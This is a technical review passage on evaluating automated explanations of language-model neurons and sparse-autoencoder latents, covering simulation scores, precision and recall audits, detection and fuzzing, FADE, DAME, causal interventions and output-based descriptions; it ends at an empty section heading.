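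If a study scores several concepts separately and keeps the best, adding more can't lower the score. If the simulator receives them all in one explanation, a wrong concept can lower the score by making the explanation too broad. But a wrong concept may never come up in ten short texts. In that case, adding "badminton" to the explanation "days of the week" wouldn't lower the score, and a long list of rare concepts could include a few that match by chance.

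Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, found many concepts per neuron by starting from the neuron's weights instead of its top texts. Their method, ROTATE, measures how strongly the weights match each token in the model's vocabulary. In two models, neurons already known to encode a single concept tended to match a few tokens very strongly and the rest hardly at all. ROTATE searches for directions close to the neuron's weights that have this pattern. After finding one, it hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all. A language model describes each direction using its tokens and the texts that match it best, then merges many of the descriptions into a summary of the neuron.

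Avrahamy and colleagues compared these summaries with Choi and colleagues' descriptions for 150 Llama neurons. A judge model saw a text that activates the neuron and chose the better description. The ROTATE summaries had their largest lead on moderately activating texts, ranked between 100th and 500th, where they won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. This fits the idea that descriptions based on the most strongly activating texts miss other things that neurons respond to.

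However, the judge never saw texts that leave the neuron inactive, so it could not penalise a summary for being too broad. A summary of dozens of directions is likely to mention something relevant to almost any text. A separate test shows that many of the concepts are doubtful. Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write texts that fit the description of a single direction, and checked whether these texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. Between 46% and 71% of the descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer, but so did about a fifth of the randomly chosen concepts used as a baseline.

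For image models, *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits neurons rather than their explanations. It takes the image regions that activate a neuron most, records how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to each activation, and clusters regions with similar patterns of contributions. If a neuron responds to dogs, violins and oceans, three different sets of earlier neurons probably drive it, so there should be three clusters. DUNE then replaces the neuron with one subunit per cluster and divides the incoming weights among them. If an earlier neuron contributes mainly to one cluster, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. Otherwise the subunits share it. The subunits always add up to the original neuron's weighted sum, so the network's output doesn't change.

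Splitting neurons into subunits made the units of DINOv2, an image model, much easier to explain. Bağcı and colleagues describe each unit with a single concept and measure how well the concept predicts the unit's activations on the whole set of images. This score rose from 10.5 for the original neurons to 34.1 for the subunits. A second score, for how similar a unit's top images are, rose from 36.2 to 64.9. Unlike a best-of-five score, the first score depends on how well the concept predicts both weak and strong activations. Its increase is the best evidence among these studies that single neurons combine signals that are easier to explain separately.

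The separate signals may still be related concepts. If DUNE split a "pets" neuron into one subunit for dogs and one for cats, each subunit's top images would resemble one another more than the neuron's did, and "dog" and "cat" might predict the subunits better than "pet" predicted the neuron. The scores would rise, just as they would if DUNE split a neuron that responded to dogs and violins.

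## Explanations tested as yes-or-no predictions

The simulation score combines different kinds of error into one number. A simpler approach treats an explanation as a claim about when a unit is active, so "days of the week" means that the unit is active on days of the week and on nothing else. Researchers can then collect inputs that might contradict the claim and count how many do.

### An audit of 300 high-scoring neurons

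Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's explanations as yes-or-no predictions. They picked 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They counted a neuron as active on a word if its activation there was above zero.

For each neuron, they built two sets of test sentences. The first checks whether the neuron is active on everything the explanation covers. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each one. The second checks whether the neuron is active on anything else. To build it, they searched a large collection of texts for words that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those words fit the explanation. For explanations about spelling, which GPT-3.5 judges poorly, they used a small program instead.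 They also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 score of 0. GPT-4's explanations therefore contain information about their neurons, but they are much less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests.

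The audit is stricter than the original score in that it counts a barely positive activation as much as the strongest one. OpenAI claimed only that an explanation scoring 0.8 covers most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Some of the missing recall may come from weak activations that OpenAI's explanations were never meant to cover.

Among the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so an explanation that scored 0.95 was no more likely to pass the audit than one that scored 0.8. But all 300 original scores lie between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range. The audit therefore doesn't show that the original score is uninformative over its whole range.

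Huang and colleagues use an invented case to explain how a poor explanation can get a high score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If half the test sentences contain "2001", the explanation's precision is 0.5. The five top texts behind the original score all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them correctly, and the mistake can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random texts. If a fraction p of all texts contain "2001", the probability of this is

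1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the probability is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, an explanation that is wrong for half of what it covers could get a perfect score.

Going by the audit's averages, a neuron used to detect its concept would be active on 64% of the concept's instances, and half of its activations would be on something else. The share of mistaken activations would probably be higher in ordinary text, because the test sets were built to contain many instances of each concept. A neuron labelled "deception" with these averages would miss about a third of deceptive passages, and half of the passages it flagged would not be deceptive. OpenAI cautioned that its techniques had a long way to go before they could reveal behaviour like dishonesty.

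### What the explanations missed

Most of the activations that the explanations did not cover were on inputs unrelated to the explanation. These inputs formed coherent concepts, as one would expect if the neurons are polysemantic and GPT-4 described only one of each neuron's concepts.

Other errors are harder to classify. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations by hand and found at least six neurons that also respond to the opposite of the concept in their explanation. One neuron, explained as responding to small or minor changes, was just as active on words like "major" and "enormous". It may respond to a single concept, the size of a change, with the explanation covering only half of it.

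The neuron explained as "days of the week" was also active on names like "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and it tended to be inactive on days that didn't. It may respond to certain names after "on" rather than to two unrelated concepts, days and websites. In that case, the explanation's low precision and low recall have the same cause, and a better explanation would correct both.

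Some explanations are also too vague to test. Over 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether this covers pasta, so the explanation could lose precision if the neuron ignores pasta or recall if it responds to pasta, depending on the reading. Explanations about the form of a word, which leave less room for interpretation, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, instead of English. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) similarly describes units in a structured language.

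Concepts also seem to be spread over many neurons. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to detect each explained concept from several neurons. The average F1 score was 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose explanations were most similar to the concept, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from a layer. With a single neuron, the corresponding scores were 0.60 and 0.29. The explanations therefore help somewhat in choosing one neuron, but help little in choosing 16.

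### Detection and fuzzing

An audit like this requires new sentences for every neuron. Paulo and colleagues designed two tests, detection and fuzzing, that use existing text, need fewer resources, and can cover millions of SAE latents. Because a latent is zero on almost every token, a yes-or-no prediction can capture most of the variation in its activation.

In detection, a language model called the scorer reads an explanation and five 32-token excerpts, then predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in each excerpt. In one example, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The right answer is yes for an excerpt about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

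In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the marks are in the right places. If "tight end" is marked in the excerpt about Gronkowski, the correct answer is yes. Another excerpt is about coaches of the offensive line, but "about" and "men" are marked, so the correct answer is no. The scorer has to identify which words activate the latent, not just the topic of the text.

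The worked example also shows that an explanation can be too vague to determine the answers on its own. In the detection answer key, an excerpt about a player at tackle fits the explanation, but one about a defensive end does not. In the fuzzing key, a mark on "end" in "Defensive end" is correct.

The tests give different results when an explanation is right about the tokens but not about the context. An explanation describing verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised marks on phrases like "is needed". It scored 0.43 on detection, because many texts contain such verbs and the latent activates on few of them. Another explanation, about web addresses that contain search parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because a simulator has to predict which parts of the address activate the latent, while a fuzzing scorer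 only has to judge whether the marks are on an address.

Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. The table gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 excerpts each.

| Test | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

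Simulation costs at least five times as much even with the all-at-once method, and about 30 times as much token by token.

Paulo and colleagues tested whether fuzzing and detection, which need less compute than simulation, agree with human judgement. They had people rate 81 explanations against a total of 700 excerpts, on a scale from 1, for an explanation unrelated to the text, to 4, for one that describes the active tokens. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so both tests agree with people about as well as simulation does. With only 81 explanations, fuzzing's higher correlation could be due to chance. The rating method also resembles the one in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where every rated text activates the latent. If every excerpt here did too, the human ratings don't penalise explanations for being too broad.

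### What a detection score means

Half of the excerpts in the main experiments activate the latent. Suppose a latent has k equally common concepts, and the explanation describes one of them perfectly. A perfect scorer then recognises 1/k of the activating excerpts and rejects all the others, so its accuracy is

½ + 1/(2k)

If a latent responds to several equally common concepts, a perfect description of one of them would get a detection score of 0.75 for two concepts, 0.67 for three and 0.6 for five. The median score for the larger Gemma SAE was 0.74, close to the two-concept figure. Scorer errors can also produce this score, so it doesn't show that a typical latent has two concepts.

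As with the simulation score, an explanation that is too broad is penalized much less, because random excerpts rarely contain a counterexample. In a test with 100 excerpts of each kind, one mistake lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

EleutherAI, the research group behind the two tests, acknowledged in a July 2024 post that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and experimented with excerpts that activate similar latents instead. For example, suppose a latent responds only to phrases like "don't stop" but its explanation is "the word 'stop'". An excerpt that activates a latent for "stop" in general would expose the mistake.

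In these early experiments, the fuzzing scorer also recognised most correct marks but missed almost all wrong ones, even though the wrong marks were on randomly chosen tokens. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer. Random marks may also contain clues that let a scorer answer without using the explanation.

### Strong and weak activations

The examples given to the explainer affect which of these errors occur in an explanation. If the explainer is given only the texts that activate a latent most, it tends to describe what those texts share, which is often more specific than what the latent responds to overall. The resulting explanation is good for rejecting texts that don't activate the latent, but it misses many of the weaker activations.

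Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest activations are on the word "buffer". From these examples, the explainer wrote that the latent responds to things that separate or protect. When it was given examples from the whole range of activation, it also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The latent seems to respond to a sequence of letters, which isn't apparent from the strongest examples because they all contain the same word.

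A wider range of examples can also make an explanation worse. For another latent, the strongest examples led to an explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. Examples from the whole range led to a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Overall, though, the wider range helped a little, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 compared with 0.73 for the top examples alone.

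A test that uses only the strongest activations would not show this difference, because it would leave out the texts that the narrow explanation misses. OpenAI's explanations, which GPT-4 wrote from five top texts, had low recall, as expected. But their precision was only 0.64, so explanations drawn from top examples aren't always precise either.

### Writing texts to fit the explanation

Overly broad explanations are easier to catch if a language model writes new texts to fit them, as in Huang and colleagues' audit. EleutherAI tested 300 explanations of GPT-2 latents this way, with a model writing ten texts for each. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the texts activated the latent. The explanations may have left out something required to activate the latent, or the model may have written poor examples.

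The latent itself may also be the problem. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using an explanation. They showed a language model 15 excerpts that activate a latent and had it write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. This approximates the precision of an explanation that covers exactly the kind of text in the examples.

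The study used an SAE with a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. These 82 latents look easy to interpret from their activating examples, but they are poor detectors of the concept those examples suggest.

The failures don't seem to be due to bad writing. People who didn't know which texts had failed to activate a latent compared 62 of the failed texts with real activating examples. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of other texts that did activate the latent.

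Feature absorption is one known cause of low precision. It occurs when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A latent for mathematics may be zero on a text about algebra because the SAE has a separate latent for algebra. The explanation "mathematics" would then have lower precision, even though the general latent isn't polysemantic.

Only about 6% of these latents had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, which suggests that most well-explained latents are fairly consistent. However, Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they began with. They excluded latents that were too rare and those that often became inactive when the excerpts were shortened. This probably removed latents that depend on a long context, so the result may not hold for the whole SAE.

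### Separating the errors with FADE

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines texts written for the test with natural texts in four scores. Different faults lower different scores, so the pattern of low scores helps identify what is wrong.

Clarity measures whether the description is good enough to write activating texts from. A language model writes texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary texts. Let P be the probability that a written text activates the unit more than an ordinary one does. The score is

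clarity = |2P − 1|

A useless description gives P = 0.5 and a clarity of 0, and a perfect one gives P = 1 and a clarity of 1. Because of the absolute value, a neuron that represents its concept with negative activations can score well too. (Ties presumably count as half. Otherwise a latent that was zero on every text would get a perfect score.)

Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts only. A language model reads texts that activate the unit to different degrees and rates the concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in each. The score leaves out the partial cases and compares the unit's activations on the other two groups.

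Purity measures how much of the unit's strong activation the description covers. It uses the same rated texts, ranked from highest to lowest activation. Each text that contains the concept gets a score equal to the share of texts, from the top of the ranking through that text, that contain the concept. Purity is the average of these scores. If only the first and third texts contain the concept, their scores are 1/1 and 2/3, and the purity is 0.83.

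Polysemanticity can lower a neuron's purity much more than its responsiveness. For example, the neuron that responds equally to days and colours might be given the description "days of the week" and tested on 10 texts with days, 10 with colours and 80 with neither. A text with a day activates the neuron more than all 80 texts with neither and, on average, 5 of the 10 with colours. P is therefore 85/90, and the responsiveness is 0.89. But days and colours are mixed at the top of the ranking, so the purity is only about 0.57.

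Faithfulness measures the unit's effect on the model's output. Researchers set the unit's activation to various levels while the model generates text, and measure the share of texts that contain the concept. The score is the largest increase in that share over its value with the unit at zero, divided by the largest possible increase. If the share rises from 10% with the unit at zero to a maximum of 40%, the faithfulness is 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 0.33. A low score can mean that the description fits the unit's inputs but not its effect on the output.

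Puri and colleagues illustrate the other three scores with real latents:

| Fault | Scores that fall |
|---|---|
| The description is "belt", but the latent responds to "under someone's belt" | Clarity |
| The latent responds to "each" but also to many unrelated words | Clarity and purity |
| The description captures the main concept of a polysemantic latent | Purity |
| The description is much too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

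In the first case, the natural sample probably contained few other mentions of belts, so "belt" was enough to pick out the strongly activating texts. A model that writes its own texts about belts will mostly write about clothing, which shows that the explanation leaves out context.

Like recall, purity doesn't show whether the texts that the description misses belong to a second concept or to a broader concept that the description only partly covers.

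The table gives average scores for units in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, described by the same method.

| Units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 latents | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The latents have higher purity than the neurons, which fits the idea that they are more monosemantic. Their lower clarity suggests that their descriptions often leave out necessary context, as in the "belt" example. The larger SAE scores lower than the smaller one on every measure, whereas Paulo and colleagues found that larger SAEs score higher on detection and fuzzing. The two studies used different models, but the different tests may also explain part of the disagreement. Latents in a larger SAE tend to be more specific, so a slightly too broad description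 is more likely to produce texts that fail to activate them, and detection rarely includes such texts.

Puri and colleagues also tested Choi and colleagues' descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores had slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, but lower purity. A high simulation score therefore did not indicate that a description covered everything that strongly activates the neuron.

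FADE also depends on a language model's judgment. GPT-4o mini rated the texts, and its ratings matched GPT-4o's in 89% of cases. They matched for only 45% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as partly containing the concept, so GPT-4o mini may have put some ambiguous texts into the two groups that count toward the score.

### The most dominant latents

Averages like these weight all latents equally, but a few latents account for much more of an SAE's activity than the rest. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance as its share of the total latent activation on a token, averaged over many tokens. If three latents have activations of 6, 3 and 1 on a token, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the SAEs they studied, which have at least 4,000 latents each, the ten most frequently active latents together account for a median of 7.8% of the activation.

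Their test, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), divides the latents into quarters by dominance and samples 20 from each. A language model explains each latent in at most 15 words, using the 20 texts that activate it most. A judge then reads the explanation and three new texts, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ranks the texts by how strongly it expects them to activate the latent. The latent's score is the share of these questions in which the judge gets the whole order right, and its dominance does not affect that score. Guessing would get one in six right, or 17%.

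Zhang and Wang use rankings because a yes-or-no test on random texts may never expose an explanation's flaws. If a latent responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, and the sample mentions neither, a scorer with the explanation "Socrates" can answer no every time and be right. Paulo and colleagues' detection test avoids this problem by always including activating texts. It still ignores activation strength, which DAME takes into account.

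Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ranked the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the others. The dominant quarter did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference was statistically significant for five of the seven types of SAE, and was largest for BatchTopK, at 5.9 percentage points. The dominant latents did slightly better in two types, Gated and JumpReLU.

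A gap of 2.3 points is small, and a latent can score lower without being polysemantic. Suppose a latent is monosemantic and only signals whether a concept is present, so that differences between its strong and medium activations are noise. A perfect explanation would help the judge find the text without the concept, but not rank the other two texts. The judge would get the whole order right only half the time. Dominant latents might also represent broad concepts that are hard to describe in 15 words.

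Zhang and Wang checked some of these possibilities. The gap remained when they allowed longer explanations, compared latents that were active about equally often, or used a more capable explainer and judge on six of the SAEs. They also trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts, which requires no explanation or judge. For each latent, they measured the difference between its correlations with the best-matching and second-best-matching concepts. In 71 of these SAEs, this difference was significantly smaller for the dominant quarter, so the most active latents were less closely tied to a single concept.

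## Whether the explained concept matches the unit's effect on the output

Most of the scores so far measure only how well an explanation predicts a unit's activations, so they can't show whether OpenAI's full-stop neuron prompts a capital letter or counts sentences. Looking at what the model writes next doesn't show which either, because a capital letter usually follows a full stop, and the neuron would be active just before it even if it only counted sentences. Finding out requires changing the neuron's activation and seeing how the output changes.

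Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this point in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Statistics computed from natural texts depend only on how the model responds to the activations that occur in those texts. An intervention can push the activations in a direction that none of the texts do. For a broad class of models, the statistics are compatible with any response in that direction.

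In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. One statistical method ranked 39 latents as relevant to this kind of question. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changes the probability, but setting the 23rd to zero raises it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it shows only that a top-ranked latent can affect the output less than a lower-ranked one.

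They also tested predictions for many latents in four pairs of models and SAEs. Among the latents whose removal had any effect, linear probes fitted to the activations correctly predicted the direction of the effect for only 17% to 35%. The model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, predicted it correctly for 91% to 97%. The probes probably did worse than chance because they use only the last token's activations, so they predict no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens.

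### Putting simulated activations into the model

OpenAI did propose a score that changes activations, the ablation score, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as the gold standard. The researchers run the subject model with the simulator's predictions in place of the neuron's real activations, and measure how much its next-token probabilities change. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For comparison, they run the model again with the neuron fixed at its mean activation. The score is

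ablation score = 1 − Dₛ ÷ Dₘ

Dₛ is the average divergence from the normal output when the simulated activations replace the real ones, and Dₘ is the average divergence when the mean activation replaces them. If Dₛ is 0.002 and Dₘ is 0.01, the score is 0.8. A perfect simulation scores 1, and a simulation that changes the output as much as the mean does scores 0. Unlike the correlation, the ablation score drops if all the predictions are half the right size.

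Because of the cost, OpenAI mostly used the correlation instead. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found it a "reasonable proxy", but they give no figure for how closely the two scores agreed.

Even a perfect ablation score wouldn't show what the full-stop neuron does. If the simulator predicts every activation correctly, replacing the real activations with its predictions doesn't change the output, so "full stops" scores 1 whatever the neuron's role. The ablation score gives more weight to errors that affect the output, but it only tests predictions of the activations.

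### Swapping activations between inputs

Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's best-scoring explanations had low precision and recall. They also tested whether the model uses the explained concepts. Their method, the interchange intervention, replaces a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another.

They illustrate it with the prompt "The year after Y is", where Y can be any year. Suppose the model answers correctly for every year, and a neuron's explanation is "years".

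1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

The experiments used other tasks, two for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. These concepts cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, or 27%. In one task for locations, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". When it is given activations from the same sentence about France, it should answer "Paris". Huang and colleagues checked that GPT-2 XL could do each task without an intervention and then tested 256 pairs of inputs per task.

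They swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by the scores of their explanations and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%. They measured the share of pairs for which the answer changed as expected, and compared it with two baselines. One baseline chose the same number of neurons at random, and the other chose neurons with high activations on the concept's tokens in the test inputs and low activations on the other tokens.

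On most tasks, the neurons with matching explanations did no better than random ones. For numbers, they did better than random neurons but still far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. Someone who wanted to edit how the model handles locations would do about as well picking neurons at random as searching the explanations for places.

The second baseline, however, also relies on activations, and it found neurons that affect the answer. So activations can be a useful guide to a neuron's role, at least for these tasks. The baseline had an advantage because it used the test inputs themselves, but its results suggest that much of the problem lay in GPT-4's explanations, which often misdescribed when the neurons were active.

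### One neuron among many

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer. The explanations could still be right if many neurons carry each concept. For example, "years" could be the correct explanation for each of a thousand neurons. If one of them is given its value for 2000, the other 999 still indicate 2023.

Several results support this reply. Swapping all the neurons did change the answers on every task. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons most closely correlated with a concept (1,280 neurons in GPT-2 XL) accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, the swaps worked only when they covered several consecutive layers.

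The measure also misses small effects. It counts a swap as a success only if the model's answer changes to the expected one, so a neuron that makes "2001" slightly more likely doesn't count. FADE's faithfulness measure, on which neurons scored close to zero, similarly records only whether the concept appears in the text. Gurnee and colleagues measured prediction error instead, and could detect the effect of a single French neuron in a much smaller model.

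The failure of single neurons is therefore weak evidence against their explanations. The failure of the groups is stronger evidence, because if the explanations were accurate, swapping many neurons with the same explanation should have a larger combined effect than swapping random ones.

Tests on groups of neurons can also give false positives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a group of twelve neurons that passed the usual test, which compares the effect of setting the group to zero with that of setting random neurons to zero. The paper warns that a group can pass this test without carrying any information specific to the question, because the model may need those neurons to work normally whatever the question is. It recommends replacing the neurons' activations with ones from other inputs, as interchange interventions already do. This keeps the neurons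 working but changes the information they carry.

### Explaining the effect itself

All these tests start from an explanation of what activates a unit. Paulo and colleagues instead explain what a latent does to the output, and score that explanation separately. Their example is a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. No simple description covers the texts that activate it, and its detection score is only 0.6. It activates where the next word is likely to concern reputation, so predicting its activations would require predicting much of what the model is about to write.

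To explain a latent's effect, they increase its activation at the end of ten prompts and show a language model which next tokens become more likely. To score the explanation, they take 30 other prompts and have the subject model continue each one twice, once normally and once with the latent increased. A scorer then reads each continuation, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the explanation as the missing words. The intervention score is

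S = average of log p(z | changed text) − average of log p(z | normal text)

where z is the explanation. If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 2% after a normal continuation and 10% after a changed one, that pair contributes ln 5, or about 1.6.

A strong enough intervention would make almost any latent look easy to explain. If the model repeats "school" after every prompt, the scorer will easily recognise "school". Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions of the same strength. Paulo and colleagues define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the next-token probabilities have moved. They adjust each latent's increase until the divergence is within about 10% of a chosen value.

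In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the latents had higher intervention scores than those of an untrained SAE, and higher than the same latents with shuffled explanations. These scores had a slight negative correlation with the latents' fuzzing scores, so latents whose inputs were easy to describe tended to have effects that were slightly harder to describe. The two scores used different explanations of each latent, so the correlation doesn't show how well an explanation of the inputs predicts the effect. In early layers, nearly all the intervention scores were low, and they had little correlation with the fuzzing scores.

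Averaging over prompts can also hide differences in what a latent does in different contexts, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes comparing a latent's effects across contexts. A latent that promotes legal terms in one kind of text and sports terms in another would be polysemantic in its effects, even if a single concept described everything that activates it.

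### Descriptions based on promoted tokens

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual descriptions, written from top-activating texts, with two kinds based on a unit's output. VocabProj multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. TokenChange increases the unit's activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns each list into a description.

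They tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the subject model wrote three sets of texts, one with the unit amplified and one with each of two random units amplified. A judge had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

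Descriptions written from top-activating texts did better on the input test, and those based on promoted tokens did better on the output test, often by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Choi and colleagues' neuron descriptions had the best results of all on the input test but did worse than the output-based ones on the output test. Combining the methods usually worked best on both tests. Still, success on the output test reached only about 66% for units in the residual stream and 45% to 50% for those in MLP layers.

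Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 "dead" latents, which no text in a large collection had activated, and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, based on the tokens that latent promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Sentences written from the descriptions activated only 12% of the revived latents, while the beginning-of-text marker followed by just one of the promoted or suppressed tokens activated 73%.

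A more recent method, DAFI, uses an agent to improve its descriptions over up to ten rounds. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had it describe what activates a latent, what the latent promotes, and how the two are connected. They scored an output description by how much of the increase in token scores it covers, minus a penalty for tokens that the latent actually suppresses. DAFI averaged 66.7% on 100 latents, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. However, it used about 150 times as many tokens per latent and could revise its descriptions in response to this score.

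### Coherent inputs, coherent effects, or both

The two descriptions of a unit may express the same concept in different words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 SAE latents, using descriptions that passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description, and for another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together. One latent, for example, is active on sentences about competition in business and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13% had no clear relation between the descriptions.

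Liu and colleagues found more disagreement. Of 215 latents with sound descriptions of both inputs and outputs, 70.7% had different input and output concepts. Most of these differing concepts were related, but 7% of all the latents had no apparent connection between the two.

| Latent is active on | Latent promotes | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" | same concept |
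| tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" | related concepts |
| legal citations | "Code", "amended", "statutes" | related concepts |
| "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" | no clear connection |

The 70.7% figure depends on how finely one divides concepts. Many people would say that the third latent's inputs and its effect on the output share one concept, legislation. The "progress" latent is a clearer mismatch. It is monosemantic judged by its inputs, and its effect is also coherent, but amplifying it to make the model write about progress would produce British English instead.

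Other latents are coherent only in what activates them or only in how they affect the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that is strongly active on the word "primary". Amplifying it a little has no visible effect on the subject of the text, and amplifying it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes "hair". When it is amplified by a suitable amount, the model completes a sentence about what a woman saw by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. But none of the tokens that most activate this latent are among those it promotes.

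Arad and colleagues compute an input score and an output score for each latent, using the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most active tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce a token from the list when they amplify the latent after a neutral prompt. The "primary" latent scores 0.82 on input and almost zero on output, while the "hair" latent scores 0 on input and 0.81 on output. In samples of 100 latents per layer from two sizes of Gemma 2, few latents scored high on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, and both were low in between.

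A latent can have a low input score even if its inputs are coherent. For example, a latent that is active on "her long blonde" and promotes "hair" would score 0. The "reputation" latent is better evidence than a low score that a latent can have a coherent effect without coherent inputs, because Paulo and colleagues looked for a simple description of its inputs and didn't find one.

The distinction matters most for steering, or changing a unit's activation to push the model's text towards a concept. People usually choose which latents to steer by reading the texts that activate them. Steering worked two to three times as well on a standard benchmark after Arad and colleagues discarded the latents with low output scores.

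## Control experiments with corrupted labels and random networks

Researchers can test an explanation score by corrupting a correct explanation, which should lower the score. They can also replace the trained network with a random one, where a high score can't be evidence of anything the network learned.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues used corrupted explanations to test 18 scores, which cover nearly all the ways earlier studies had scored descriptions of a unit's inputs. They first wrote each score as a function of two lists, s(a, c). The list a holds the unit's activation on every input, and c holds a number, usually 1 or 0, for how well each input fits the explanation. The numbers in c may come from a labelled dataset, paid workers or a simulator, but the formula is the same. The simulation score, for example, is the Pearson correlation between a and c.

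Besides precision, recall, F1 and intersection over union (IoU), the formulas include:

- Cosine similarity, which is the correlation without first subtracting the averages.
- Mean activation difference (MAD), the unit's average activation on inputs that fit the explanation minus its average on the rest.
- AUC, the probability that a random input that activates the unit fits the explanation better than a random input that doesn't, with ties counting as half.
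- Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which ranks the inputs by how well they fit the explanation and averages the precision over all levels of recall.

### Missing and extra labels

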